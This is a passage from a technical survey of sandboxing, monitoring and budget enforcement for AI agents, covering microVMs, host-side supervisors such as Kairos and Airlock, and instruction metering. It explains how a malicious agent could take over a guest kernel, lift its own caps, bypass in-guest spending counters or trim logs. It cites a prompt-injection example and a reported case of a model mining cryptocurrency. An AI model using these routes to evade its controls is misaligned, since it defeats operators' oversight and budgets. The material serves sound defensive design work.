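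Podala Narasimha's sample configuration uses gVisor and allows one core, 1 GB of memory and 512 MB of temporary disk space. It withholds the access token that the agent could use to control the cluster. This also helps keep the agent from starting new sandboxes with their own limits.

Podala Narasimha recommends a temporary sandbox for each session and separate caps on actions and spending. He reports no measurements of how well this design resists attacks or how much it slows agents down. The design assumes that the Kubernetes control software and the kernel on each machine remain secure, although gVisor or Kata makes that kernel harder to reach.

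Hosted services offer similar settings. Modal's *Sandbox resources and pricing* distinguishes the resources a customer requests from the limit a sandbox can reach. One example requests half a core but allows up to four. Modal particularly recommends setting limits when an AI agent controls what runs in the sandbox.

### Pausing, saving and destroying a guest

The host can stop a virtual machine without the guest's cooperation. Each virtual core runs only while its thread runs on the host, so when the host pauses those threads, the guest kernel and every program running on it stop. As with a frozen control group, the guest keeps its memory and can resume later.

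A monitor that supports snapshots can save a paused guest's memory, processor state and device state to files. The host can then free the memory and restore the guest later. Firecracker's snapshots do not include the contents of the virtual disk, so the operator has to keep a matching copy of the disk.

Restoring a snapshot also restores any budget counter inside the guest. Suppose an agent has a 20-dollar budget, and the operator saves the guest when its counter shows 5 dollars spent. The agent continues until it has spent 18 dollars in total, and the operator then restores the snapshot. The counter shows 5 dollars again and allows another 15, so the agent can spend 33 dollars in all. A counter outside the guest would still show 18 dollars and allow only 2 more.

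The host destroys a Firecracker guest by killing its monitor process, which ends every program in the guest at once. AWS routinely replaces guests this way and keeps each Lambda environment for at most 12 hours.

Stopping a guest ends its use of processor time but may leave its files on disk. Docker keeps a stopped sandbox, with all its installed packages and containers, until someone removes it, so the files of stopped agents can accumulate.

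### Flaws in the hypervisor and shared hardware

If an attacker exploits a flaw in Firecracker, the jailer may still contain the attack. A flaw in KVM could be worse because KVM is part of the host kernel.

iximiuz Labs' *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, a lesson from a training site, is offline for this reason. Its operators switched off nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run inside another, after a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel. Their notice reports no attack on the site. It does show that an operator may have to stop offering virtual machines while waiting for a fix, especially when the host is itself a rented virtual machine.

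Guests also share physical parts of the processor, so one guest may be able to infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing, as in the Spectre family of attacks. If the stolen secret is a key for a paid service, the attacker can spend money without exceeding its own guest's limits. Agache and colleagues recommend several defences and stress that no single layer can stop all such attacks. AWS switched off simultaneous multithreading, a feature that lets two threads share one physical core.

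Sharing hardware can also distort an agent's budget without any theft. An agent that constantly moves data through memory can slow other agents on the same hardware while staying within its two cores. Their tests then need more core-seconds to do the same work and may reach their limits sooner. Placing a suspicious agent alone on a physical machine avoids both problems but costs much more.

### Graphics processors

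Firecracker does not support graphics processors because AWS removed their drivers to keep the monitor small. Other monitors can assign a graphics processor to a guest, whose driver then communicates directly with the hardware. The monitor no longer handles each request, so it cannot limit the work with a token bucket. The host can still control how many graphics processors the guest has and for how long. A guest with one processor for one hour can use at most 3,600 GPU-seconds, but the agent could use all of them to mine cryptocurrency, as Alibaba's ROME model apparently did with some of its training capacity.

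gVisor reaches graphics processors through a component called nvproxy, which passes permitted requests to the driver on the host. This keeps some software between the agent and the hardware, but the host's driver becomes another large component that has to withstand hostile requests.

Perot and Chen kept the graphics processors out of their agents' sandboxes. A separate sandbox ran the language models, and the agents sent it requests over a network. Perot and Chen set no per-agent limits, so one agent could have kept the model server busy. Because the agents reach the models over a network, however, an operator could put a gateway in front of the server to cap the number of tokens each agent uses.

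## Where the supervisor runs relative to the agent's virtual machine

The supervisor is the program that applies policy to an agent's requests, holds the agent's credentials and records what the agent does. How much an operator can rely on it depends on whether it runs inside the guest or on the host, because an agent that takes control of the guest's kernel can change every limit that software inside the guest enforces, but not the host's limits.

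### Three agents in an 8 GB virtual machine

Suppose an operator runs three agents in one virtual machine with 8 GB of memory and six virtual cores. Control groups inside the guest cap each agent at 2 GB and two cores, which leaves 2 GB for the guest kernel and other programs.

If one agent exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it can remove its own 2 GB memory cap, stop the other two agents and take nearly all of the guest's 8 GB, but the hypervisor still keeps the guest from exceeding 8 GB. The agent's limit on processor time also rises from 7,200 core-seconds an hour to 21,600, the most that six virtual cores can supply.

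The host measures the guest as a whole, so its figures might not reveal the takeover. The operator can still stop the virtual machine after 60 minutes, but this also stops the two agents that did nothing wrong.

If a limit exists only inside the guest, nothing outside enforces it when an agent bypasses it. Suppose the guest holds the model provider's access key and a 20-dollar counter for each of three agents. An agent can use the key without going through its counter, and can then spend more than the combined cap of 60 dollars unless something outside the guest enforces a total.

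With three virtual machines of 2 GB each, an agent that took over one would get at most 2 GB. However, each guest needs memory for its own kernel, and an agent cannot easily borrow memory that another leaves idle. An agent and its sub-agents can share a guest with less risk to the budget, because they normally share one budget.

### Four places for a supervisor

A supervisor that runs in the agent's process gives the least protection, because the agent's code can change it. NVIDIA criticizes the safeguards built into the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor for this reason.

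A supervisor that runs as a separate process in the same guest relies on the guest kernel to protect its memory and files from the agent. An agent that controls the kernel can read the supervisor's credentials, rewrite its policy and delete its log.

A supervisor on the host keeps working even if the agent compromises the guest kernel. The agent has to escape from the virtual machine before it can tamper with the supervisor, but an escape that gives it full control of the host exposes both the supervisor and the resource limits.

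The operator can also run the supervisor in a second virtual machine with its own kernel. If this is an ordinary virtual machine, an attacker who controls the host's operating system can still read and change its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and a small layer of firmware protect the guest's memory and processor state from that attacker.

| Where the supervisor runs | What defeats it | Limits that can still hold |
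|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Agent-written code in that process | Those of the guest kernel, the host and outside services |
| Elsewhere in the same guest | Control of the guest kernel | Those of the host and outside services |
| On the host | Control of the host | Those of outside services |
| In a second virtual machine | Control of that machine, or of the host if the machine is not confidential | Those of the host, if it is still sound, and outside services |

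A supervisor in any of these places has to process requests the agent wrote, so a flaw in the supervisor's code can also defeat it. A confidential virtual machine depends on its firmware and processor as well.

### OpenShell's move out of the guest

OpenShell is NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox alongside the agent. The supervisor started the agent with reduced rights, restricted its access to files, sent its traffic through a proxy and added credentials to approved requests.

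When the sandbox was a virtual machine, the supervisor ran in the guest. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, firewall rules on the host blocked unsolicited incoming connections and most access to the host. But the supervisor in the guest enforced the rule that all outgoing traffic use the proxy, so an agent that controlled the guest kernel could have removed that rule.

By November 2026, NVIDIA had moved the supervisor out of the sandbox. In its current description of OpenShell's architecture, the supervisor runs in its own container when the agent runs in a Docker container, and as a process on the host when the agent runs in a virtual machine. The virtual machine has no network device, only an authenticated channel to the supervisor, which opens approved connections for it. A helper program runs alongside the agent, starts it and passes on its requests, but holds no service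 credentials and makes no policy decisions.

The new supervisor can apply quite detailed rules. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* gives the example of letting an agent read from a service but not make changes through the same interface. How well the supervisor withstands an attack still depends on the kind of sandbox. If the supervisor and the agent run in neighbouring containers, they share the host's kernel, and a flaw in it could expose both.

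If the supervisor disconnects, the helper freezes the agent, and only the same supervisor process can resume it. This protects against an ordinary crash. An agent that controls its guest's kernel could prevent the freeze and keep using processor time, although it would have no network access without the supervisor. The host has to pause or kill the virtual machine to stop the agent from using the processor.

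The effect of OpenShell's processor and memory settings also depends on the kind of sandbox. An operator might try to set the running example's limits with `--cpu 2 --memory 4Gi`. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes* explained that Docker enforces these values as limits, while Kubernetes also reserves the same amounts for the sandbox. For a virtual machine, OpenShell accepted both flags but did not change the machine's size, so the operator had to set `vcpus` and `mem_mib` in the configuration of OpenShell's management service instead. Someone who tested the flags with Docker and then switched to virtual machines for better isolation could lose the intended limits without an error message.

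### Kairos: a monitor on the host

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a microVM and puts a monitor on the host. The agent's access to its working folder, the network and its terminal goes through programs on the host. The monitor receives the same file and network operations whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it wrote, so hiding a command in a script does not bypass the monitor.

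The design has three guarantees, which apply even to a fully malicious agent:

- Every effect on the outside world passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable from outside.

These guarantees assume that the microVM has no other channels to the outside, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model provider does not help the attacker. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the microVM, hidden communication channels and attacks on availability. Kairos also keeps the agent's file changes on the host, so these changes need a storage quota, as in SideKernel.

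The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone records a change in Git. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. Kairos defers the decision by saving the script in a temporary layer over the working folder and letting the agent continue. When the agent next records a change, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy blocks the request, and Kairos can then discard the script.

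A separate language model or a person decides what happens to deferred effects, but cannot override the policy's refusals. Network requests need more care than file changes because nobody can take them back once they are sent. Kairos can hold a request that would change something, such as a purchase, and give the agent a stand-in reply. No money is spent until the monitor releases the purchase. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it loads a web page, the request has to wait for a decision.

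Hempel and colleagues tested the decisions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and 2.7% with Kairos. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, the agent completed 42.7%. In another benchmark, where an attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded with Kairos and 52.4% without a defence.

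The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter passed each tool call to the monitor without using a microVM. The results measure how well Kairos chooses what to release, not how well it confines a malicious agent. Those choices also depend on the agent not deliberately disguising the data it handles, whereas the confinement does not.

In separate timing tests, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request. The language model that decided deferred effects added more noticeable overhead, increasing token use by 17.7% in runs without attacks and 33.6% in runs with them. The operator has to budget for those tokens.

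### Airlock: two confidential virtual machines

Kairos needs a trustworthy host, but *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, Imperial College London and Microsoft, 2026) describes a system that enforces its policy even if the host is malicious. Its threat model assumes that the attacker controls the agent, has escaped from the sandbox inside the guest and has taken over the guest's kernel, and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be helping the agent. The processor, its firmware, the supervisor's virtual machine and the user who chooses the policy must still be trusted. The threat model excludes physical attacks.

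Airlock runs the agent, its tools and its sub-agents in one confidential virtual machine. A second one, the Airlock VM, contains OpenShell's supervisor, the policies, the credentials and the log. Both use Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which trusted firmware controls the page tables of confidential guests. Airlock uses a modified version of this firmware, which gives the two guests a block of memory only they can use. The firmware also stops the agent's guest from sharing memory with the host, and delivers signals between the two guests without involving the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change these rules once they are in force.

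Because the host starts both guests, the user needs evidence that it started the right ones. The firmware provides an attestation, a statement containing fingerprints of the initial software and of the rules connecting the two guests. The attestation identifies the software at startup, but does not show whether an attacker has compromised it since.

The agent's guest has no network card or disk that it can use on its own. A network request takes the following route:

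1. A helper next to the agent intercepts the request and passes it to the Airlock VM.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the supervisor opens the connection through the Airlock VM's own network card.
4. The supervisor passes the data between the agent and the outside service.

An agent that takes over the helper can invent requests, but the supervisor still checks each one. The agent also receives only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved services. Control of the guest therefore does not directly expose the real credentials, though a service could still reveal one by repeating it in a reply.

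The Airlock VM also stores the agent's entire file system. It checks file requests from all programs in the agent's guest against a list of paths that the agent may read or write. To save time, the guest can cache files it has read and batch its writes.

### A log that survives a later break-in

A service in the Airlock VM logs the active policies, decisions about files and every new connection. Recording each read and write would take too much space, so the service summarises them in one record per open file. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the record before it, so changing an old record creates a mismatch with the hash in the next one.

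About every two seconds, the service sends the new records to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record, but file operations continue without waiting.

If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the records already in the ledger remain intact. But the attacker could remove the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Each ledger entry is limited to 8 KiB. When the records don't all fit, the entry contains only a count of those left out, and the attacker could delete their local copies. Entries written after the takeover can't be trusted, because the attacker controls the service that writes them.

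Abdollahi and colleagues base their case for Airlock's security on its design. Their experiments measure speed and include no attacks. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code, 629 of them in the firmware, but the Airlock VM also runs a complete Linux kernel, which by default processes network data from the agent. The agent can reach the Airlock VM only through a socket device and a file-system device, which limits opportunities for attack. Even so, the trusted software is far too large to meet Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to test completely.

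### Speed on a development board

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing features was available, so the team measured Airlock's speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. Its Rockchip RK3588 chip lacks those features, so the team used software called OpenCCA to imitate them. They tested Airlock's functions separately in QEMU, which can simulate the missing features but not their speed. The speed measurements are therefore estimates for future hardware, and the board could not provide Airlock's full protection.

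The agent's virtual machine had two virtual cores and 2 GB of memory, and the Airlock virtual machine had one core and 1 GB. When a single virtual machine was used for comparison, it had all three cores and 3 GB.

| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signal and reply between two guests, median | 38.5 µs | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and echo, median | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
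| 256 KB message and echo, median | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Agent task without the log, mean | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Agent task with the log, mean | 85.7 s | 95.0 s |

Signals were faster than in the comparison system, where they passed through the host. Large transfers were slower, with socket throughput of 4.1–13.5 gigabits per second, 51–70% lower than between two processes in the same virtual machine. In most file tests, performance fell by at most 14%. The exception was a test that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing, where the median delay was 2.5 times as long.

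The task times come from 12 tasks that an agent called OpenClaw performed six times on each system. Local work, such as shell commands and file access, took 33% longer with Airlock. Whole tasks took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of the time waiting for the model. The log delayed each new encrypted connection by 259 milliseconds, or about 3.8 seconds in total for a typical task with 14.6 connections. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the agent took a different number of steps from run to run, so small differences in total time may have other causes.

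AMD and Intel also make processors that support confidential virtual machines, but adapting Airlock to them would need those companies' cooperation. The supervisor could also run on a network card with its own processor, an approach NVIDIA is pursuing with its BlueField-4 card. Such a card could enforce network rules outside the host, but the host would still control its own processor cores.

### Processor and memory budgets still depend on the host

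Airlock's guarantees do not cover denial of service. Arm's firmware protects the contents of a confidential guest's memory, but the host still allocates that memory and decides when each virtual core runs, so it can delay or stop either guest. Stopping the Airlock VM does not let the agent bypass the supervisor's policy, because the agent then loses access to the network and to stored files.

With an honest host, the running example's processor and memory limits hold against a malicious agent as they do for an ordinary virtual machine. But the operator also has to count the Airlock VM, because the agent's requests create work there. If the agent's guest has two cores and 4 GB, and the Airlock VM has the prototype's one core and 1 GB, the two guests together can hold 5 GB and use up to

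(2 + 1) cores × 3,600 seconds = 10,800 core-seconds

in an hour. Giving each guest one core would bring the total back to 7,200. A shared limit of two cores would have the same ceiling, but a busy agent could then slow down its own supervisor.

If an attacker controls the host, the time limit can fail. The host could let the agent's guest run for a whole day, and nothing in Airlock would end the run. The agent would still have to send its network requests through the supervisor, and the real credentials would remain in the Airlock VM.

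A spending limit could therefore survive an attack on the host that defeats a processor limit, but Airlock's policies do not include a spending limit. They specify which services and files an agent may use, but not how much it may use them. Airlock also does not cover misuse of permitted services, so it would not limit how many servers an agent rents from a company it is allowed to contact.

An operator could add a spending counter to the Airlock VM, where the agent cannot change it. But Arm's architecture does not protect stored data, so a malicious host could reset the counter by restoring an older copy of the disk. Abdollahi and colleagues have built an early version of Airlock with ShieldFS, a file system that detects such restores.

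## Counting instructions in a language virtual machine

A kernel or hypervisor measures an agent's processor use in time, and an outside program has to stop the agent when the total reaches its cap. A language virtual machine can enforce a cap on the total itself, because it controls the execution of every bytecode instruction. It assigns each instruction a number of units, deducts them from an allowance each time the instruction is executed, and stops the program when the allowance runs out.

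### A price for every instruction

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Set *F*, the remaining allowance, to the program's budget.
2. Look up *p*, the price of the next instruction.
3. If *p* is greater than *F*, stop the program.
4. Otherwise subtract *p* from *F*, execute the instruction and go back to step 2.

The runtime can determine how much of the budget an instruction will use before executing it, whereas a model call's use may be unknown until the call ends. Total use therefore never exceeds the budget, and the runtime doesn't need to reserve any of it in advance.

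Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from *n* down to 1, and every instruction costs one unit. Two instructions set the sum to 0 and a counter to *n*. Each pass through the loop then takes four: check whether the counter is 0, add it to the sum, reduce it by 1 and jump back. One last check ends the loop, so the whole program costs

2 + 4*n* + 1 = 4*n* + 3 units.

With a limit of 10,000 units, the program can add up 2,499 numbers, which uses 9,999 units. Adding up 2,500 would take 10,003, so the runtime stops the program just before it finishes.

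If the programmer forgets the instruction that reduces the counter, the loop would run forever, using three units on each pass. After the two opening instructions, the remaining 9,998 units are enough for 3,332 complete passes and two more instructions. The program then stops, without the runtime having to recognise that the loop is endless.

Checking the allowance before every instruction is slow. A faster runtime deducts the combined amount for instructions that always run together, such as the addition, the reduction and the jump in this loop.

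### Telescript's permits

Programmers gave agents allowances long before language models existed. In the 1990s, General Magic developed Telescript, a language for "mobile agents", which were ordinary programs that could move from one computer to another while running. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes a shopping agent that travels to a warehouse's computer, waits there for a price to fall and returns home with the result. Because the agent ran on a stranger's computer while its owner was absent, both the stranger and the owner had a reason to limit it.

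Telescript used permits to limit agents. *More crypto in real life…* (1994), a mailing-list message, explains that permits protected users from badly programmed agents that might "run away" and use up resources the user had to pay for. Permits also protected service providers from malicious agents.

General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) lists three numerical limits in a permit. They capped the agent's age in seconds, its size in bytes, and its spending in "teleclicks", a unit of charge for computation and other services. Prices in teleclicks could vary between places and over time. An agent could hold several permits, one for its whole life and others from the network region and the computer it was visiting. The Telescript engine, which interpreted the agent's code, applied the lowest value of each limit. An agent with 10,000 teleclicks from its owner and 6,000 from the region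 could spend only 6,000 there.

A new agent's allowance came out of its creator's, as in Foster's 2026 proposal for dividing budgets among child agents.

The engine destroyed an agent that exceeded its permit, along with any unfinished work. An agent could prepare for this by setting itself a stricter temporary permit. Exceeding that permit caused only an error, which the agent could handle. White's shopping agent limited itself to 90% of its time and computation and kept the rest for the journey home.

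These accounts come from the company that designed the system, so they explain how the limits worked but are not evidence that the engine could withstand a hostile agent.

### Aroma's limits for Java agents

Java became a popular language for mobile agents, but its security system could only permit or forbid an action. An operator could let a program write to the disk but could not limit how much it wrote. In *State Capture and Resource Control for Java*, Suri, Bradshaw and colleagues addressed this with Aroma, a Java-compatible virtual machine they built at the University of West Florida for a mobile agent system called NOMADS.

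Aroma could cap disk space and the total bytes an agent read or wrote, on disk and over the network. If a request would exceed a total, Aroma raised an error before carrying it out. It could also limit the speed of these transfers by delaying them without telling the agent.

Groth and Suri (2000), in *CPU Resource Control and Accounting in the NOMADS Mobile Agent System*, added processor controls to the existing disk and network limits. An operator could set a percentage of processor time or a number of bytecode instructions per millisecond. Both settings limit how fast an agent runs but not how long, so the operator still needed some other way to end the run.

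Processor control slowed programs on Aroma by 6.6–6.9%. Aroma was already slow because it had no just-in-time compiler to translate bytecode into machine code as a program ran. Counting instructions would probably slow programs by a larger percentage in a compiled runtime, where each instruction takes much less time.

Aroma could also save a running program's complete state and resume it on another machine, so enforcing a limit did not have to destroy the work done so far. Suri, Groth and Bradshaw used this in *While You're Away* to run programs on idle office computers. When the owner came back, the system moved the program off the computer and later resumed it elsewhere from the same instruction. A central server recorded what each program had used and credited points to the owners of the computers.

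### Fuel and epochs in Wasmtime

WebAssembly is a bytecode format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, translates the bytecode into machine code before running it. To limit a program, Wasmtime inserts machine instructions that check whether the program may continue.

Fuel is one form of limit, an allowance of the kind described above. An example in Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* gives a program 10,000 units to calculate a Fibonacci number, then refills the allowance for each subsequent number until a calculation runs out of fuel. The program stops at the same point each time the example is run.

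The other form uses epochs. The host raises a counter at intervals, for example once a second, and each program has a deadline set as a value of that counter. *PR #3699 Add epoch-based interruption for coop* (cfallin, 2022), the proposal that introduced epochs, places a check at the start of every function and at every jump back to the start of a loop. These checks are enough to catch a runaway program, because finite code can run indefinitely only by repeating a loop or calling more functions.

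An epoch check only compares two numbers, while fuel also requires a running total. According to Wasmtime's documentation, epochs slow a program by around 10%. Fuel slows it more, but the documentation gives no figure.

Epochs are less predictable because they depend on the clock. The same program might finish on one run and miss its deadline on the next because the machine was busy. The starting time can matter too. If the counter rises every second and the deadline is the next rise, a program that starts 0.9 seconds after a rise has only 0.1 seconds to run. The host also has to keep raising the counter, or the deadline never arrives.

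With either method, the host can choose between a trap, which ends the program, and a yield, which pauses it and returns control to the host. After a yield, the host can grant more fuel or a later deadline, and the program continues where it stopped. Neither option undoes what the program has done outside the runtime, such as writing half a file.

Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends fuel when a run has to be exactly repeatable. Crabbox's documentation describes a fuel measurement of a Go program and explains that the processor model and the machine's load do not affect the count. But a program that reads the clock, a file or a reply from the network may take a different path on the next run and use a different amount of fuel. Crabbox therefore fixes these inputs, along with the version of Wasmtime.

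### Gas in the Ethereum Virtual Machine

Ethereum is a public network whose computers all run the same small programs, called smart contracts, and must agree on the results. The Ethereum Virtual Machine assigns every operation an amount of gas, and the person who starts a program pays for the gas it uses. A program that runs out of gas stops at the same operation on every computer. A time limit would not work, because a fast computer might finish a program that a slow one had to stop.

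When a call runs out of gas, the network undoes the call's changes to stored data but keeps the fee, since its computers have already done the work.

| | Wasmtime fuel | Wasmtime epochs | Ethereum gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs out | Units for executed instructions | Time on the clock | Units for operations and stored data |
| Same stopping point each time | Yes, with the same inputs | No | Yes |
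| Cost in speed | More than epochs | About 10% | Built into every run |
| Unfinished work | Ended or paused, not undone | Ended or paused, not undone | Undone, but the fee is lost |

The network can undo a smart contract's partial work because the contract changes only data that the network keeps. An agent's runtime can't reverse the effects of sending an email or renting a server.

### Exact counts and inexact prices

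An operator usually wants to limit processor time, and an exact instruction count does not translate exactly into time. If an instruction of type *i* costs *pᵢ* units and takes up to *tᵢ* seconds, a program with an allowance of *F* units can keep a core busy for up to

*F* × (the largest value of *tᵢ*/*pᵢ*) seconds.

Suppose an addition takes 1 nanosecond, a read from main memory takes 100, and each counts as one unit. A limit of 1 billion units then allows one second of additions or 100 seconds of reads. To guarantee that a program stays under the running example's 7,200 core-seconds, the operator could allow only 72 billion units, and a program that only did additions would stop after 72 seconds. Counting each read as 100 units would fix this case, but a read might take only 1 nanosecond if the data is already in the processor's cache, and the count for that read would then be 100 times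 too high.

Ethereum's developers plan a general revision of gas prices in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. Silva (2025), in *Glamsterdam Repricings*, gives the lack of consistent prices as the first reason for the revision. *Glamsterdam repricings* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) explains that some operations cost too much gas, which leaves capacity unused, while others cost too little, which prevents the network from safely raising its overall limit. Silva and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8007*, list 18 related proposals for the upgrade.

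Glen, Glen and Silva (2025), in *EIP-7904*, propose new prices for computation. The method in Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *New gas cost proposal for EIP-7904* (2026) starts from a target speed of 60 million gas per second:

new price = 60,000,000 × running time in milliseconds / 1,000.

An operation that takes one microsecond would cost 60 gas. If its old price was 30 gas, a program could spend 60 million gas on it and run for two seconds instead of the intended one. Several programs, called clients, can run Ethereum's code, and the method uses the slowest time measured among the major ones. If three major clients take 0.4, 0.6 and 1 microsecond, the price is still 60 gas, which keeps the slowest client within the target but overstates the time the other two need.

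Gas prices also go out of date. According to Coin-Turk's *Ethereum Vakfı, Glamsterdam öncesi L1 sözleşmeleri için uyardı*, Ethereum last changed its prices for stored data in 2021, and the amount of stored data has grown considerably since.

Correcting the number of units an instruction counts for can break programs that worked before. If the addition in the summing loop counted as two units instead of one, adding 2,499 numbers would use 12,498 units and no longer fit within the allowance of 10,000. Ethereum has this problem with contracts that set fixed gas allowances. Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility* reports that the Ethereum Foundation contacted more than 50 affected companies, and that developers postponed the upgrade from December 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Most contracts should keep working, and a higher gas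 limit is enough to fix many of the others.

An operator who meters an agent's programs has an easier task than Ethereum. The operator can measure how much each instruction should count toward the budget on a single type of machine, change those amounts at any time, and add a limit on processor time as a second safeguard. Ethereum can't add such a limit, because the same program would then stop at different points on different computers in its network.

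### Work outside the count

A program can start work on the host that takes far longer than the request itself. For example, a WebAssembly program might call a host function that compresses a 1 GB file. The call might use only a few units of fuel, but the compression could take the host 20 seconds, and the program could repeat the call thousands of times.

The host function therefore needs its own fuel charge. At 1,000 units per megabyte, the host would deduct 1 million units for the file before starting, or refuse the call if the program had too little fuel left. Wasmtime lets the host read and set a program's remaining fuel, so a host function can make this deduction itself. Similarly, Telescript services charged agents in teleclicks, and agents incurred storage charges for as long as they used the storage.

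Some resources need separate limits because their use depends little on the number of instructions executed. A single WebAssembly instruction can request a large block of memory, so the host also has to limit how much memory the program can hold at once. A program waiting for a network reply executes no instructions and uses no fuel. Epoch checks do not end the wait either, because they run only when the program's own code is running, so the host has to put a timeout on the function that is waiting.

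An instruction count can limit a malicious program as well as a runaway one, but only for instructions that the language virtual machine executes. WebAssembly code can read and write only the memory that the runtime gives it, which does not include the fuel counter. A Python program in the same process as its harness has no such restriction. WebAssembly's protection depends on the runtime and its compiler having no exploitable flaws, since a program that escaped would have all the rights of the surrounding process. An operator can guard against this by running the language virtual machine inside a container or a hardware virtual machine.

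### Small programs and coding agents

Instruction counting works best when an agent writes a short program for a single job, such as sorting a table or checking a calculation. The program needs few outside functions, so the operator can decide how many instructions each one counts as. The budget stops an endless loop at the same instruction every time. The runtime also starts quickly because it does not boot an operating system.

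The operator still has to limit the total across programs. The harness can do this as Telescript did, by deducting each new program's allowance from the agent's remaining total.

To fix a bug, a coding agent may have to run Git, a package installer, a compiler and the project's tests, most of which are native programs or start native programs. A WebAssembly runtime can execute only WebAssembly, so someone would first have to compile each tool to that format. Many also need to start other processes, open network connections or load native libraries, and may not work without changes. The test suite also has to run in an environment close to the real one, or a passing test is weak evidence that the fix works.

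A host function that starts native programs would avoid the conversion, but the runtime cannot count those programs' instructions, so they would need control groups.

An agent's harness could combine the two methods by running small calculations in a language virtual machine with a fuel limit and sending compilers and tests to a container or a hardware virtual machine. Both would count toward one total budget.

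### What agent runtimes meter

Rivet's agentOS is a runtime for agents that offers instruction counting as one limit among many. It runs JavaScript, Python and WebAssembly programs in sandboxes with their own simulated files and process tables. Rivet's *Resource Limits* lists these limits on execution:

| Program | Limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Fuel | None |
| WebAssembly | Processor time of the program that runs it | 30 seconds |
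| JavaScript | Processor time | 30 seconds |
| JavaScript | Elapsed time | None |
| Python | Elapsed time | 5 minutes |

Fuel is therefore optional, and by default agentOS relies on a time limit. One configuration example sets the fuel to 30,000 units. If each unit covered one instruction, the summing loop could process only 7,499 numbers, so an operator should measure how much fuel real programs use before copying the value.

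Memory and storage have separate limits, including 128 MiB for a WebAssembly program's memory. The operator can raise any limit, but the code in the sandbox cannot. When use passes about 80% of a limit, agentOS logs a warning. A program that reaches the limit gets an error.

These defaults do not set a budget for a whole task. The documentation does not specify whether the 30 seconds of JavaScript time cover one run or everything in the sandbox. If every run gets a new 30 seconds, 240 runs can use 7,200 core-seconds. An agent's turn also has no time limit of its own, so the operator has to enforce the 60 minutes separately. None of the limits is in tokens or dollars. The cap of 100,000 prompts per session limits the records that agentOS stores, regardless of what each prompt costs.

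The source code of Harn, a programming language for agents with its own bytecode virtual machine, includes an "autonomy budget" that limits how many agent loops can start per hour and per day without human approval. When an agent reaches the limit, the virtual machine blocks the next loop before any model call and sends a request to a reviewer. This keeps the number of unapproved loops within the limit but, like an iteration cap, does not limit the resources each loop uses.

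Despite its name, the autonomy budget is a rate limit. The hourly count resets at the start of each clock hour, so an agent with a limit of ten could start ten loops at 10:59 and another ten at 11:00. The code also keeps the counts in memory, so a restart would clear them unless something else restored them.

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents another language for agents that compiles to bytecode. Turn makes a model call part of the language and checks that the reply has the required structure. If it doesn't, the virtual machine calls the model again, by default up to three times, so one request makes at most four model calls. Turn also sends the model at most 100 recent and 200 older entries from the conversation history, but it doesn't limit the length of an entry or the number of standing instructions.

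Beyond these limits, Kizito describes no budget for instructions, time, tokens or money. A program that makes 1,000 model requests in a loop could trigger 4,000 calls, and nothing in the language would stop it from starting the loop again. Turn's scheduler lets each turn, its basic unit of agent work, run until it finishes or suspends itself, so an endless loop that never suspends would keep running until something outside Turn killed it. Turn also passes heavy computation to WebAssembly components or outside services, which would need their own limits.

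Turn could probably support a budget without a redesign. Its virtual machine already executes the program one bytecode instruction at a time, so it could deduct from the budget at each instruction. It can also save an agent's complete state, which took less than 7 milliseconds in a test with 5,000 stored items. An agent that ran out of budget could then wait for the operator's decision and continue from the same instruction.

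## Tokens, money and cloud services used from inside a sandbox

Control groups, hypervisors and instruction counters measure work only on the operator's machine. When an agent calls a model or rents a server, its sandbox only sends a short message and waits for the reply. Most of the computation happens in another company's data centre, where the operator's kernel and hypervisor have no control.

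### Small requests and large bills

If preparing and sending a request takes 10 milliseconds of processor time, the running example's ceiling of 7,200 core-seconds allows 720,000 requests. If each request is a model call that costs 18 cents, the total is 129,600 dollars, even though the agent never uses more than its two cores. The provider's rate limits would probably interrupt the agent long before that, but providers don't set those limits to suit a 20-dollar task.

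Network limits are not much better at stopping an agent from starting cloud servers. A token bucket limits traffic by counting bytes, and a request to start a server may be no longer than a request to list existing ones. A firewall can restrict the agent to approved companies, but if the cloud provider is one of them, both requests get through. Because web connections are normally encrypted, a firewall that only forwards the traffic cannot distinguish between the two requests.

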